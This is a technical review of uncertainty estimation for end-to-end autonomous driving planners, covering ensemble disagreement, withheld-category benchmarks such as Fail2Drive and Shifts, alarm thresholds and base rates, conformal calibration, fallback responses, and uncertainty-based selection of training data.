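In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos, Tigas and colleagues ran this kind of test in CARLA on a planner they call robust imitative planning. Its ensemble of networks rates paths instead of returning steering angles. Given sensor data x, network k assigns each path y a probability density qₖ(y | x), which is high if an expert driver would probably take that path. The density is a product of bell curves, one for each future position given the positions before it. Each network learns from its own random resample of the expert's recordings.

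The uncertainty of a path is the variance of its log-densities across the networks:

u(y) = Varₖ[log qₖ(y | x)]

To choose a path, the planner looks for the highest value of

minₖ log qₖ(y | x) + log p(G | y)

The last term is high for paths that end near the goal G. Because the planner takes the minimum of the networks' ratings, a path gets a good rating only if every network rates it well. A second version uses the average instead.

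Suppose two paths both end at the goal. Three networks give path A log-densities of −1, −2 and −9, and path B log-densities of −4, −4 and −5. Path A has the higher average (−4 against about −4.3), but path B has the higher minimum (−5 against −9). Path B is the better choice if path A crosses the central island of a roundabout and only the third network gives it a low density for that reason.

The variance is 12.7 for A and 0.2 for B. Filos and colleagues calculate the alarm for the path the planner chose, so a planner that avoids disputed paths also tends to keep the alarm low. Anyone using the variance to find gaps in the data should therefore record it for the rejected paths as well.

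The networks learned from recordings of CARLA's rule-based autopilot driving in a single town. The recordings contained no hills, roundabouts or turns at unusual angles. The test suite, CARNOVEL, has 27 routes that include these features or go through a busy town, with ten runs on each. The table shows the share of runs in which the car reached its destination without an infraction. "Best case" is a control version that replaces the minimum with the maximum.

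| Test | One network | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74% | 69% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 70% | 75% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 6% | 38% | 42% |
| Busy town | 47% | 51% | 65% | 63% |

The worst-case rule doubled a single network's success rate on roundabouts, but the car still failed in more than half of the runs. That gain and the averaging rule's gain on hills are each about twice their standard error. The other gains over a single network are less certain. In the busy town, an earlier method that received the simulator's exact state instead of sensor data did as well as either rule, with a 65% success rate.

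The code sketch in OATML's *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), the Oxford group's blog post about the method, swaps the worst-case and best-case rules. Its worst-case branch minimises the smallest of the negative log-densities, which is the best-case rule. A programmer who used that branch as written would get 6% on roundabouts instead of 42%.

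To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes for each planner and looked at its uncertainty four seconds before each crash. They judged the ensemble's variance to be a useful warning, but not the single network's log-density. They plotted these results, but in the text they give no detection rate and describe no crashes that the variance missed. The failures they illustrate are instead ones where the variance rose but the planner still found no good path.

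For those cases, Filos and colleagues built a version in which the autopilot takes over whenever the variance passes a threshold, which they set to allow a fixed share of misses. The networks then train on the autopilot's actions. On the hardest tasks, the success rate rose with the number of these demonstrations, though the researchers warn that the networks may forget their earlier training.

They also tried choosing from a fixed list of 64 paths. This made planning 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but was not useful in unfamiliar ones. Planners such as Hydra-MDP also choose from a fixed list, so they might have the same problem, although Hydra-MDP's list is 128 times as long.

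### Withheld cities and manoeuvres in later tests

These ensembles did much worse in a larger test with real traffic. *Shifts* (2021) introduced a dataset of 600,000 scenes from Yandex's self-driving cars. The test portion includes certain cities and kinds of precipitation that are left out of the training portion. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) compared how well several scores separate these withheld conditions from familiar ones. Two versions of robust imitative planning with five networks had AUROCs of 0.521 and 0.509, little better than guessing. With one network, the AUROCs were 0.528 and 0.518.

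The models in this test predict the paths of other vehicles from recorded positions and information about the surroundings instead of camera images. Rain probably affected this data only by changing how people drove, and people in a new city may drive much like people elsewhere. An end-to-end network would also receive images of wet roads and unfamiliar buildings, so these low figures do not apply directly to it.

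De Vita and colleagues' own score reached 0.710. To compute it, the software splits a vehicle's recorded past into two halves, and an additional network predicts the second half from the first. The second half has already happened, so the software can calculate the prediction error immediately. The score is the length of the gradient of this error with respect to the numbers entering the last layer, or roughly how strongly those numbers would have to change to improve the prediction.

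The error measure by itself had an AUROC of only 0.51. Part of the reason may be how it treats predicted precision. For a single bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the error measure is

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

and the size of its gradient with respect to μ is |y − μ| / σ². If the prediction is off by 0.1 metres and σ is 0.1, the error measure is −1.8 and the gradient is 10. If the prediction is off by 1 metre and σ is 1, they are 0.5 and 1. The error measure is higher in the second case, but the gradient is higher in the first, where a very precise prediction turned out slightly wrong.

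The researchers also withheld manoeuvres from the first Argoverse dataset and obtained AUROCs of 0.713 for right turns, 0.703 for left turns and 0.792 for speeds above the median. However, by the thresholds they describe, the training data for each turn experiment kept only vehicles that clearly curved the other way. Nearly straight driving was therefore missing too, which is a much bigger gap than leaving out only the turns in one direction.

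The withheld manoeuvres also often had lower scores than the familiar ones, which De Vita and colleagues attribute to training that did not converge properly. If an AUROC of 0.71 depends on treating low scores as the warning, treating high scores as the warning would give 0.29. An engineer couldn't check which direction to use for a gap in the training data that nobody knows about.

Several tests have withheld situations from current end-to-end planners, but they measured how well the planners drove, not their uncertainty. In one such test, *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained the planner *SparseDrive* only on the Boston part of nuScenes. In Boston, its plans were on average 0.61 metres from the human driver's path. In three districts of Singapore, where people drive on the left, the average distance rose to between 1.06 and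 1.32 metres, and the collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%.

Testing in a new city can't show which unfamiliar feature caused the errors, because the new city differs from the old one in many ways. Sometimes there are also no results from a familiar city for comparison. *TaCarla* (2026) reports driving scores of 17, 22 and 53 out of 100 for three planners in an unseen CARLA town, and these could be due to the town or to planners that drive badly everywhere.

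*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) avoids both problems by using pairs of routes. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other a changed version, for example with an animal in place of a pedestrian. The benchmark has 100 pairs and 17 kinds of change. A rule-based planner with access to the simulator's exact state succeeded on 95% of the changed routes, so they are solvable. The success rates of seven learned planners were on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the unchanged ones. TransFuser++'s rate, for instance, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%.

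One could also use these pairs to test an uncertainty score by checking whether it is higher on the changed route than on the other. Differences in buildings or weather could not explain a higher score.

### Why a network can be confident without data

The experiments with robot arms suggested that one cause is the early layers discarding an unusual detail before the software calculates the uncertainty. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) deliberately used this effect in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*. They trained an autoencoder on images from a small robot car in one building, then used it to redraw images from another. The redrawn floors took on the colours of the first building, while doors and obstacles mostly stayed in place.

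McAllister and colleagues explain that the encoder filters out whatever varied little during training, and the decoder fills it in from the training images. When they plotted the codes of the new images, many were rare in training but few were entirely new. This is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in the other dimensions. The encoder could filter out a new obstacle just as it does a new floor colour, and the decoder could then draw empty floor in its place. The researchers therefore sample many codes for each image, hoping that the redrawn versions will vary when the original contains something unfamiliar.

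Full driving systems show similar effects. Gerstenecker and colleagues placed ordinary cars at unusual angles beside the road, and two planners, HiP-AD and TransFuser++, often reported them at the angle usual in CARLA. In another scenario, TransFuser++ detected no object where its LiDAR data plainly showed a large obstacle. A score based on the planner's list of detected objects could not respond to an obstacle missing from that list.

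Even when the information is preserved, networks with the same design, recordings and pretrained weights may all make the same mistake, as in the example of the temporary yellow lines. Nearly identical errors would explain why five networks were no better than one on *Shifts*, although the result doesn't prove that this was the reason.

Combining networks of different designs is a partial remedy, because all of them can still lack the same training data. Thuremella and colleagues combined three models, the largest of which was MTR. On the 10% of examples where MTR's errors were largest, it was off by an average of 7.48 metres, while the other two were off by 5.33 and 4.90. Choosing the examples by MTR's errors makes MTR look worse than it is, but the gap still suggests that the models have partly different weaknesses. The researchers also cite a comparison in which ensembles of mixed designs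 were more diverse than ensembles of one design and gave more accurate confidence values.

A third way networks can agree on a wrong answer is by learning the same shortcut, something that accompanies the right action in the recordings but is not the reason for it. Researchers call this causal confusion, and Filos and colleagues cite it as a danger for end-to-end driving. One possible shortcut is to repeat the car's previous action. If a driver changes action once every 30 seconds and the camera records ten images a second, this is right for 299 images out of 300. The constant-speed rule did well on NAVSIM's unfiltered scenes for a similar reason. Every network in an ensemble could learn to repeat the previous action, and they could then agree on driving straight into a new kind of obstacle.

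*Fail2Drive* contains more direct evidence of shortcuts. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score and the success rate into one number out of 100. When they removed the main warning sign from a construction site, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0, although the site still blocked its lane. When they kept the sign but removed the cones, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0. This planner receives the exact positions of all objects, so not knowing where things were cannot explain its failure. A large wall across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road, reduced the four strongest planners from about 100 to 0. These scores come from only a few routes, with about six pairs for each kind of change.

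Nobody measured whether these planners were uncertain when they failed, but one result hints that they may not have been. On roads completely blocked by vehicles or hay bales, TransFuser++ sometimes recognised a vehicle ahead and still planned to continue at full speed. If the recordings never show a lane change without cones, nothing in them would make separately trained networks disagree about staying in lane when there are no cones.

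Finally, a failure can begin with an error too small to trigger an alarm. At 10 metres per second, a heading error of 2 degrees moves the car sideways by 35 centimetres a second. In a lane with 85 centimetres to spare on each side, the car crosses the line after 2.4 seconds. Networks that differ by 2 degrees would hardly count as disagreeing, and if they share the error, they don't differ at all. Uncertainty may rise later, when the car reaches a position missing from the recordings, but by then there is less time to react.

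The autopilot drove without added steering noise, so the recordings probably contained few examples of a car returning from the edge of its lane. This makes the CARNOVEL results harder to interpret. Four seconds before a crash, the variance may have been high because the roundabout was unfamiliar or because the car had already drifted. A driver would welcome the warning in both cases, but it would help an engineer list what the dataset lacks only in the first case. Measuring the variance while the autopilot drives correctly around the roundabout would distinguish the two causes.

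### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

McAllister and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar image need not mean danger. A robot that has only driven under white ceilings can usually avoid collisions just as well under black ones. A detector that simply looks for unfamiliar images would sound an alarm throughout the building, even though the colour of the ceiling has no effect on the robot's task. They propose measuring uncertainty about something that matters for safety, in this case the time until a collision. The robot asks for help when

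μ − β · σ < 2 seconds

where μ is the predicted time to collision, σ is the standard deviation over 100 predictions, and a higher β makes it more cautious. The predictions come from the redrawn images and from several sampled networks, so σ includes uncertainty about both.

They tested this on recordings of a real remote-controlled car in a building that was not in the training data, and assumed that every request for help would prevent a crash. The table shows the share of crashes averted when the car drives itself 50% or 90% of the time.

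| Alarm | 50% autonomous | 90% autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood of the image | 23.6% | 7.6% |
| One collision network | 85.3% | 50.7% |
| Ensemble of collision networks | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble with redrawn images | 91.4% | 64.0% |

The likelihood alarm did worse than stopping at random, which would avert roughly 50% and 10% of the crashes. The autoencoder must therefore have assigned higher likelihoods to images taken just before a crash than to the average image. This may be because a nearby wall fills most of the view, and smooth images tend to get high likelihoods. Adding likelihood to the rule for the single network also made it worse, reducing the share of averted crashes at 80% autonomy from 65% to 36%.

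The results are good evidence for separating unfamiliarity from danger, but weaker evidence for redrawing the images. The ensemble accounts for most of the improvement. Redrawing added 1.8 percentage points at one setting and subtracted 1.2 at the other. In simulation, redrawing helped more clearly when walls and floors had new textures. The uncertainty also rose when an unfamiliar traffic cone came into view, as it should.

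The converse also holds, since a familiar situation can be dangerous. The following table gives an example for each combination.

| | Safe to drive on normally | Dangerous to drive on normally |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An empty motorway in daylight | A car ahead brakes hard, as in thousands of recordings |
| **Unfamiliar** | A construction site in the next lane, if the recordings show them only in the car's own lane | Hay bales across the whole road |

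A novelty detector separates familiar situations from unfamiliar ones (the table's rows), while a crash predictor tries to separate situations the car can handle from those it can't (the columns). Neither can replace the other. When Advani and colleagues tested VAD on nuScenes, where most scenes resembled the training data, it failed in almost a third of them, and a score for unfamiliar features could not identify which ones. A novelty alarm would also stop the car for an unfamiliar construction site that it could simply pass.

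Yet whether an unfamiliar scene is safe also depends on how the planner reacts. Gerstenecker and colleagues placed a mailbox on the centre line, where it did not block the car's path. PlanT 2.0 made a large evasive manoeuvre that risked a collision with other traffic, apparently because the mailbox was where construction cones usually stand. The scene should therefore count as dangerous for a planner that reacts this way. Most planners, though, handled such harmless changes well and did much worse on changes that required new behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road.

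A developer who wants better training data should look at unfamiliar situations, whether or not they are dangerous, and check whether the planner handles them. If it already handles black ceilings or hot-air balloons, new recordings of them would improve it very little. For warnings during a drive, dangerous situations matter, including familiar ones.

### What a withheld category can prove

If a score doesn't flag right turns for a planner trained without them, it is hard to trust it with subtler gaps. A success is harder to interpret, because researchers can only test situations they can think of and build. They chose the 17 kinds of change in *Fail2Drive* this way, so a score that flagged all 17 could still miss situations they couldn't think of or simulate. If the 17 had been a random sample from a larger list, flagging all of them would give 95% confidence that the score would flag at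 least 84% of that list, because 0.84¹⁷ is about 0.05.

People also tend to name things that are easy to see, such as a city, rain or a pig on the road, but a dataset may lack an unusual combination of ordinary things, like a cyclist who overtakes on the inside just as a bus pulls out. The tests above also removed their categories completely, whereas a real dataset may contain five examples of a situation that takes five thousand to learn. Those five might make the networks agree even though their predictions are still wrong. Experimenters could check this by returning the withheld recordings a few at a time and measuring the uncertainty and the driving errors at each step.

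With large pretrained models, it is unclear whether a category was absent from training. *Fail2Drive* forbids training on its scenarios but allows pretraining on images and text from the internet, because Gerstenecker and colleagues consider it impractical to trace what data such models were trained on. The training data of a planner pretrained this way may include thousands of crocodiles but no example of a driver braking for one. A low uncertainty score could then be justified for recognizing the animal but not for deciding how to drive.

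The withheld category can also influence the detector indirectly, if researchers try many scores and publish the one that detects it best. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) guards against a similar problem in measuring driving performance by keeping two CARLA towns out of training, fine-tuning, and the choice of which saved version of the network to evaluate. For uncertainty, one team could fix its score and threshold before another team chooses what to withhold, perhaps from crash reports that the first team has not read. The test would still be limited to categories that somebody could name, but the people who built the detector would not have chosen them.

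## From a score to an alarm

A car cannot act on an uncertainty score of 0.06 until someone has decided whether 0.06 is high. Developers usually decide this by setting a threshold, and its placement matters as much as the quality of the score. The car will brake needlessly every few minutes if the threshold is too low, and the alarm may not go off before a crash if it is too high.

### Fitting a threshold to normal driving

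Developers rarely have enough recorded failures to set a threshold by, and they have none from situations that nobody has recorded. Many therefore look only at normal driving and ask how high the score gets when nothing is wrong. An early example is SelfOracle, a monitor that Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Its score is the average squared pixel error of an autoencoder trained on images from normal drives. The software fits a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve for positive numbers, to the errors e from these drives:

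f(e) = βᵅ · eᵅ⁻¹ · exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

For one autoencoder, the best fit was α = 15 and β = 392, which gives a mean error of 15/392, or 0.038. The developer then chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and sets the threshold so that this share of the curve lies above it. With these parameters, a rate of 5% puts the threshold at 0.056, 1% at 0.065 and 0.1% at 0.076.

The number of false alarms an hour depends on how often the software makes a decision. A limit of 0.1% allows 3.6 false alarms an hour if the software decides once a second, but 108 if it decides separately for each of 30 images a second.

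Smoothing the score over several frames keeps a single odd image from triggering an alarm. SelfOracle averages the last k errors. Suppose k is 10, the threshold is 0.065 and the error jumps from 0.038 to 0.08 at the edge of a fog bank. The average passes the threshold on the seventh foggy image. At ten images a second and 30 miles an hour, the car has driven about nine metres into the fog by then. A monitor can instead use the highest score in each window, which reacts at once but lets one bad image trigger the alarm.

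### Seconds of warning in a simulator

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in the Udacity simulator on three steering networks, including PilotNet, that were trained to drive in normal light and weather. The test drives added rain, snow, fog, nightfall or a combination, and each effect grew and faded in a 60-second cycle. An alarm counted as a success only if it sounded in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

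With a budget of 5%, the best autoencoder caught 77% of the failures. In normal weather, it raised a false alarm in 4.6% of the windows, or about once a minute. In altered weather, it flagged 11.9% of the windows that weren't followed by a failure. (The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which does not match its results.) With a budget of 1%, the autoencoder caught 56% of the failures, and the false-alarm rates were 0.2% in normal weather and 5.2% in altered weather.

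The false alarms in altered weather count as false only if the monitor is meant to predict crashes. The training data contained no snow, so someone looking for gaps in the data would count a flag on a snowy road as correct even if the car drove on safely. The warning time is also hard to interpret. Detection was almost as good six seconds before a failure as shortly before it, and Stocco and colleagues suspect this is partly because the weather worsened gradually. The monitor may have been responding to bad weather rather than to an approaching crash.

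*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and ThirdEye, a monitor that uses maps of which parts of the image influence the steering. The researchers used the same simulator, the PilotNet design and 265 failures. Some failures happened in extreme weather or darkness, others in milder rain, fog and snow, and the rest in sunshine with networks that had deliberate training faults. The researchers took the highest score in each window, fitted a gamma distribution to the scores from normal drives, and set thresholds for false-alarm budgets from 5% down to 0.001%. They had far too few normal drives to observe a rate of one false alarm in 100,000 windows, so the strictest threshold depended on extrapolating the fitted curve.

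| Monitor | Failures caught 1 second ahead | Failures caught 3 seconds ahead | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 83% | 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 84% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 82% | 24% |

Disagreement between separately trained networks was the best signal here. It was also fast to compute, since five networks needed 2.5 milliseconds per image without a graphics processor, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. But each network took up only about 4.7 megabytes, so these times are a poor guide to how long the method would take for a planner with billions of parameters. Three seconds is enough time to stop from 30 miles an hour, which takes about two seconds of hard braking, but not from 70, which takes about four and a half.

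The ensemble's results probably look better than they would in use. Grewal and colleagues report each monitor's results at the threshold that worked best on these same failures. In extreme weather, the ensemble of five caught every failure, but only 42% of its alarms were correct, although the abstract says ensembles detect most failures "without any false alarms". The failures also came from drives recorded for earlier work, while the researchers trained the ensemble's networks themselves and kept only those that drove reliably. The ensemble's networks were therefore apparently not the ones that crashed. When a faulty network had steered the car to the edge of the road, the reliable networks may have disagreed simply because they had been trained on few images taken from there.

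Newer monitors are often designed to predict the failure itself. *EvoEye* (2026) defines its score as the risk of a collision within the next H seconds, so the warning time is part of the training labels. Such a monitor, like the classifiers trained on VAD's failures, cannot replace a novelty score for finding gaps in the data.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) checks whether the trajectories of Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model, carry out the manoeuvres in its written reasoning. The researchers examined 150 pairs of text and trajectory by hand and excluded 50 in which the reasoning was wrong about the scene, unsafe or incoherent. In the remaining 100, 26 trajectories contradicted the text, and seven of those were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones. Even if a monitor detected every contradiction, only about one in four of its alarms would therefore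 involve an unsafe trajectory. On the road, the monitor would also have to deal with the kind of flawed reasoning that the study excluded, which made up a third of the sample.

### Why most alarms would be false

Failures were common in these simulations, but unusual situations on real roads are so rare that even a very good detector would mostly flag ordinary driving. Suppose 0.03% of miles are unusual, and a detector flags 95% of them but also flags 5% of ordinary miles. A million miles then contain 300 unusual miles and 999,700 ordinary ones. The detector flags 285 of the unusual miles and 49,985 of the ordinary ones, so only about one in 176 flags is correct.

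In general, if π is the share of long-tail miles, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For half the flags to be correct, the detector can flag only 285 ordinary miles. That requires a false-alarm rate of 285/999,700, or about 0.0285%, which is 175 times lower than 5%. Catching every long-tail mile would hardly help, because it would add only 15 correct flags.

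AUROC hides this problem because it gives equal weight to all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. The detector's performance at rates below 0.0285% can therefore change its AUROC by at most 0.0003. If the scores of ordinary and long-tail miles followed two bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example would have an AUROC of 0.99. But to make half of its flags correct, a developer would have to raise the threshold until the detector caught only about a third of the long-tail miles.

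A high AUROC also doesn't mean that the chosen threshold is good. One version of SelfOracle, which predicted each image from the preceding ones, had an AUROC of 0.915, nearly the same as the best autoencoder's 0.924. But with both thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 10% of the failures, compared with the autoencoder's 77%. It raised no false alarms in normal weather, so its fitted threshold was evidently much too high.

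Published results also show the effect of the base rate. With the 1% budget, 32% of SelfOracle's flags in altered weather were right, and failures followed about 4% of the windows. The classifier that Advani and colleagues trained on VAD's motion, navigation command and planned trajectory had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.900, but 89% of its flags were right when it rejected the riskiest fifth of the scenes. It caught 57% of the failures and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the scenes without a failure, which lowered the failure rate from 31.4% across all scenes to 17.1% among those that remained. Most of the difference in the share of correct flags comes from VAD's higher failure rate, since 83% of the flags on VAD's scenes would have been right even with SelfOracle's detection and false-alarm rates.

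Common rules for choosing a threshold can also ignore the base rate. Advani and colleagues chose the threshold for their novelty scores by maximising Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which gives a percentage point of each equal weight. If 0.03% of miles are long-tail, raising the detection rate by one point catches three more long-tail miles in every million driven, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point flags 9,997 more ordinary miles.

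A search tool can be useful despite false alarms that would make a braking rule unusable. In the example, long-tail miles are 19 times as common among the flagged miles as in the whole million. If a reviewer needs ten seconds per mile, reviewing the flagged miles takes 140 hours, compared with almost 2,800 for the whole million. A car that braked at every flag would brake unnecessarily about once every 20 miles.

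### Thresholds with a guarantee

A gamma curve may fit badly in its upper tail, which is where the threshold lies. Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming any particular curve. Developers collect n scores from normal drives that they did not use for training, sort them, and use the k-th lowest as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the false-alarm budget, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 drives and a budget of 5%, k is 95. If the next drive is of the same kind as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only five of those places are above the threshold. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, whatever network and score the developers chose.

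The calculation assumes that the drives are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 scores was equally likely beforehand. Consecutive video frames violate this because they resemble each other, so developers would use one score per drive, such as its maximum. Guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate also requires a lot of data. For the 0.0285% rate in the example, developers would need at least 3,508 miles from unrelated drives. With exactly that many, the threshold would be the highest score among them, so one unusual mile could determine it.

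The guarantee also holds only on average. If 5% of drives are at night, an alarm that sounds on every night drive and never during the day stays within a 5% budget.

A bigger limitation for finding underrepresented situations is that the guarantee covers only false alarms on drives like the calibration drives, not whether the alarm will sound in a new situation. If an ensemble's networks all make the same mistake there, as with the temporary yellow lines, no threshold can separate the scene from a familiar road. Developers could calibrate on failures instead. With 99 recorded failures and the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the alarm would miss a new failure with a probability of at most 5%. But this assumes that the new failure is of the same kind as the recorded ones, and there is no reason to believe that about a situation missing from every recording.

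Developers can also use conformal prediction to draw a margin around another car's predicted path, wide enough to contain the true path 95% of the time. When the assumption fails, this is more dangerous than a faulty alarm threshold because the planner may steer close to the margin. At a new kind of junction, other cars could leave the margin far more than 5% of the time without it getting any wider.

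Several modifications weaken the assumption. The simplest is to calibrate separately for night, rain and other known conditions, which requires enough drives in each and a reliable way to recognise the condition. Another is to reweight the calibration scores to match the new conditions. If 10% of the calibration drives were rainy but 50% of drives in a new city are, each rainy score counts five times and each dry one 0.56 times. This works if the developers know these proportions and the distribution of scores within each kind of weather stays the same. Reweighting can't account for a situation absent from the calibration data, because calculating its weight would require dividing by zero.

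A threshold q can also adapt during use:

q_new = q + η · (e − α)

Here e is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and η sets the step size. With a budget of 1%, one false alarm raises the threshold by as much as 99 periods without one lower it, which keeps the long-run false-alarm rate near 1% even if conditions change. However, someone has to determine which alarms were false. If the software treats every alarm without a crash as false, then during an hour in an unfamiliar snowstorm it will raise the threshold until the alarm stops, even though the network has not learned to drive in snow.

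Another approach is to stop relying on the learned predictions when they look unreliable. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a paper on supervising planners while they drive, cites SODA-MPC, which uses an ensemble's conformally calibrated uncertainty to decide when to switch to reachability-based control. This controller plans for every position that other road users could physically reach, within assumed limits on their speed and acceleration. Safety then depends on whether those limits hold rather than on how closely the situation resembles old recordings. However, the car switches in time only if the ensemble's members disagree in the new situation.

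### What the car does next

The mildest response to an alarm is to slow down. At 40 km/h a car has 36% less kinetic energy than at 50, and the planner gets more images of the scene before the car reaches it. But drivers behind may not expect the car to slow. If it drops from 100 to 60 km/h on a clear motorway, a driver 44 metres behind who is still doing 100 has four seconds to react.

*AutoAgent0* directly tests slowing down in response to uncertainty, using the paired routes of *Fail2Drive*. The software monitored the planner *SparseDriveV2* and requested deceleration based on the entropy of its trajectory scores and the gap between the best ones. The success rate fell from 63.8 to 46.3%, or from 102 to 74 of the 160 routes, while the driving score rose slightly, from 66.7 to 67.6. On the changed routes, where the planner most needed help, the success rate fell by 20 percentage points and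 the driving score also fell. The experiment ran each route only once, but three rules that did not use uncertainty, including one that enforced safe distances, also lowered the success rate. In one case shown in the paper, one of these rules made the car brake, and it then stalled until time ran out. Centaur's fallback trajectories and EnDfuser's braking rule also did not clearly improve driving.

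A planner may be able to learn a better response to uncertainty than a fixed rule provides. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) trained a program in CARLA to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind other cars. They sometimes removed some of those cars from its view. Without a signal indicating which cars might be missing, the program learned to drive defensively all the time. With the signal, it adapted to the situation and generally arrived sooner. This shows what a perfect uncertainty signal could achieve on a very simple task. The signal never raised a false alarm and identified the kind of error, which no score in the tests above can do.

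Stopping completely is a stronger response. *Dual Stress* (2026), which studied a controller without an end-to-end network, repeated 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm and avoided 82 of them. The paper acknowledges that it did not test braking at other times. Because a stopped car rarely hits anything, braking at random times might also have prevented many of the collisions. The experiment also did not test full braking on drives that would not have ended in a collision.

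A stationary car can still cause an accident, for example just beyond a bend or on a railway crossing, and it may be unable to get going again safely. In *AutoAgent0*'s main experiment, a rule-based check of every trajectory, with a cautious fallback, reduced collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route but also lowered the success rate from 63.4% to 60.0%. Better detection of surrounding objects reduced collisions further, to 0.050 per route, and raised the success rate to 74.0%. The full system also used a vision-language model to choose manoeuvres such as reversing or passing an obstacle. This raised the success rate to 83.4% but nearly tripled collisions, to 0.145 per route, because the car moved in places where it had previously stopped. The model took seconds to make each decision, which is acceptable for a stationary car but not for one approaching an obstacle.

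Pulling over first is safer in many places, but it relies on the same perception that may have caused the alarm. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. Engineers who program a car to respond to unfamiliar situations with a standard manoeuvre are assuming that the manoeuvre will be safe in them.

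An earlier alarm leaves time for a gentler response, but it may be less reliable. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a monitor on simulated drives without any faults. Looking one step ahead, the monitor wrongly rejected 1% of planned actions and triggered 0.17 fallbacks per drive. At six steps, it rejected 11% and triggered 1.5 fallbacks per drive, but at eight steps it rejected only 2%. The reported averages are consistent with only six drives per setting, which would be too few to tell whether earlier alarms are less reliable.

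A robotaxi can also ask a remote assistant, who might recognise at once that the obstacle is a film set or a fallen banner. The car usually still has to slow down or stop to stay safe while it waits for the answer, and the connection may fail. The assistant sees the scene through the car's sensors and can miss whatever they don't show. Someone who has approved 175 harmless scenes in a row may also approve a dangerous one out of habit.

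The number of requests can also be a problem. Suppose 1,000 cars average 20 miles an hour and each raises an alarm every 20 miles, as in the example above. That makes 1,000 requests an hour. If each takes 30 seconds to answer, they fully occupy more than eight assistants, so ten could cope on an ordinary day. But if a sudden snowstorm triggers the alarm in every car at once, ten assistants need 50 minutes to answer them all, and many of the cars may be stopped in traffic while they wait.

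## Choosing new training data by uncertainty

An uncertainty score that gives too many false alarms to be used for controlling a car may still help developers choose new training data. In a method called active learning, they train a planner on some of their recordings, use it to score the rest, add the highest-scoring clips to the training set, then retrain and test. They can repeat the cycle with the new planner.

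A fleet records more driving than developers can label or train on, so they choose a limited number of clips, say 4,000. A selection rule is only worth using if it improves the planner more than 4,000 clips picked at random would. Random clips take no effort to choose and keep the mix of situations in the recordings.

### Entropy against random choice

*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for Hydra-MDP, the planner that scores a fixed list of trajectories. The researchers, from Nvidia and two universities, cut recorded drives into ten-second clips. Their larger pool, OpenScene, has 32,539 clips of everyday driving in four cities. They trained a base planner on 1,000 random clips, which left 31,539 to choose from. The smaller pool, Navtrain, comes from the same recordings, but the makers of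 NAVSIM had filtered out the trivial scenes. The base planner for this pool trained on 460 clips, which left 4,141.

The researchers compared five rules for choosing clips. The first picks clips at random. The second turns the planner's scores for its 16,384 trajectories into probabilities, averages their entropy over the 20 frames of each clip, and picks the clips with the highest average. Feature diversity, or Coreset, repeatedly adds the clip whose internal features are farthest from those of every clip already chosen. Chameleon weights each city by how its average features compare with those of the other cities, then draws clips at random using these weights. The researchers' own rule, MOSAIC, estimates how much each city's clips would improve the planner.

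After each selection, they retrained the planner from scratch and measured its EPDMS, without the second stage, on the NAVSIM test scenes. The base planner for OpenScene scored 72.0.

| Rule | 250 clips added | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory entropy | 70.78 | 71.12 | 69.94 | 73.46 | 75.63 |
| Random | 72.84 | 75.84 | 78.39 | 80.38 | 82.32 |
| Chameleon | 72.97 | 79.08 | 81.35 | 82.92 | 84.43 |
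| Feature diversity | 76.26 | 80.46 | 81.37 | 83.63 | 84.49 |
| MOSAIC | 77.38 | 81.68 | 82.78 | 84.25 | 85.02 |

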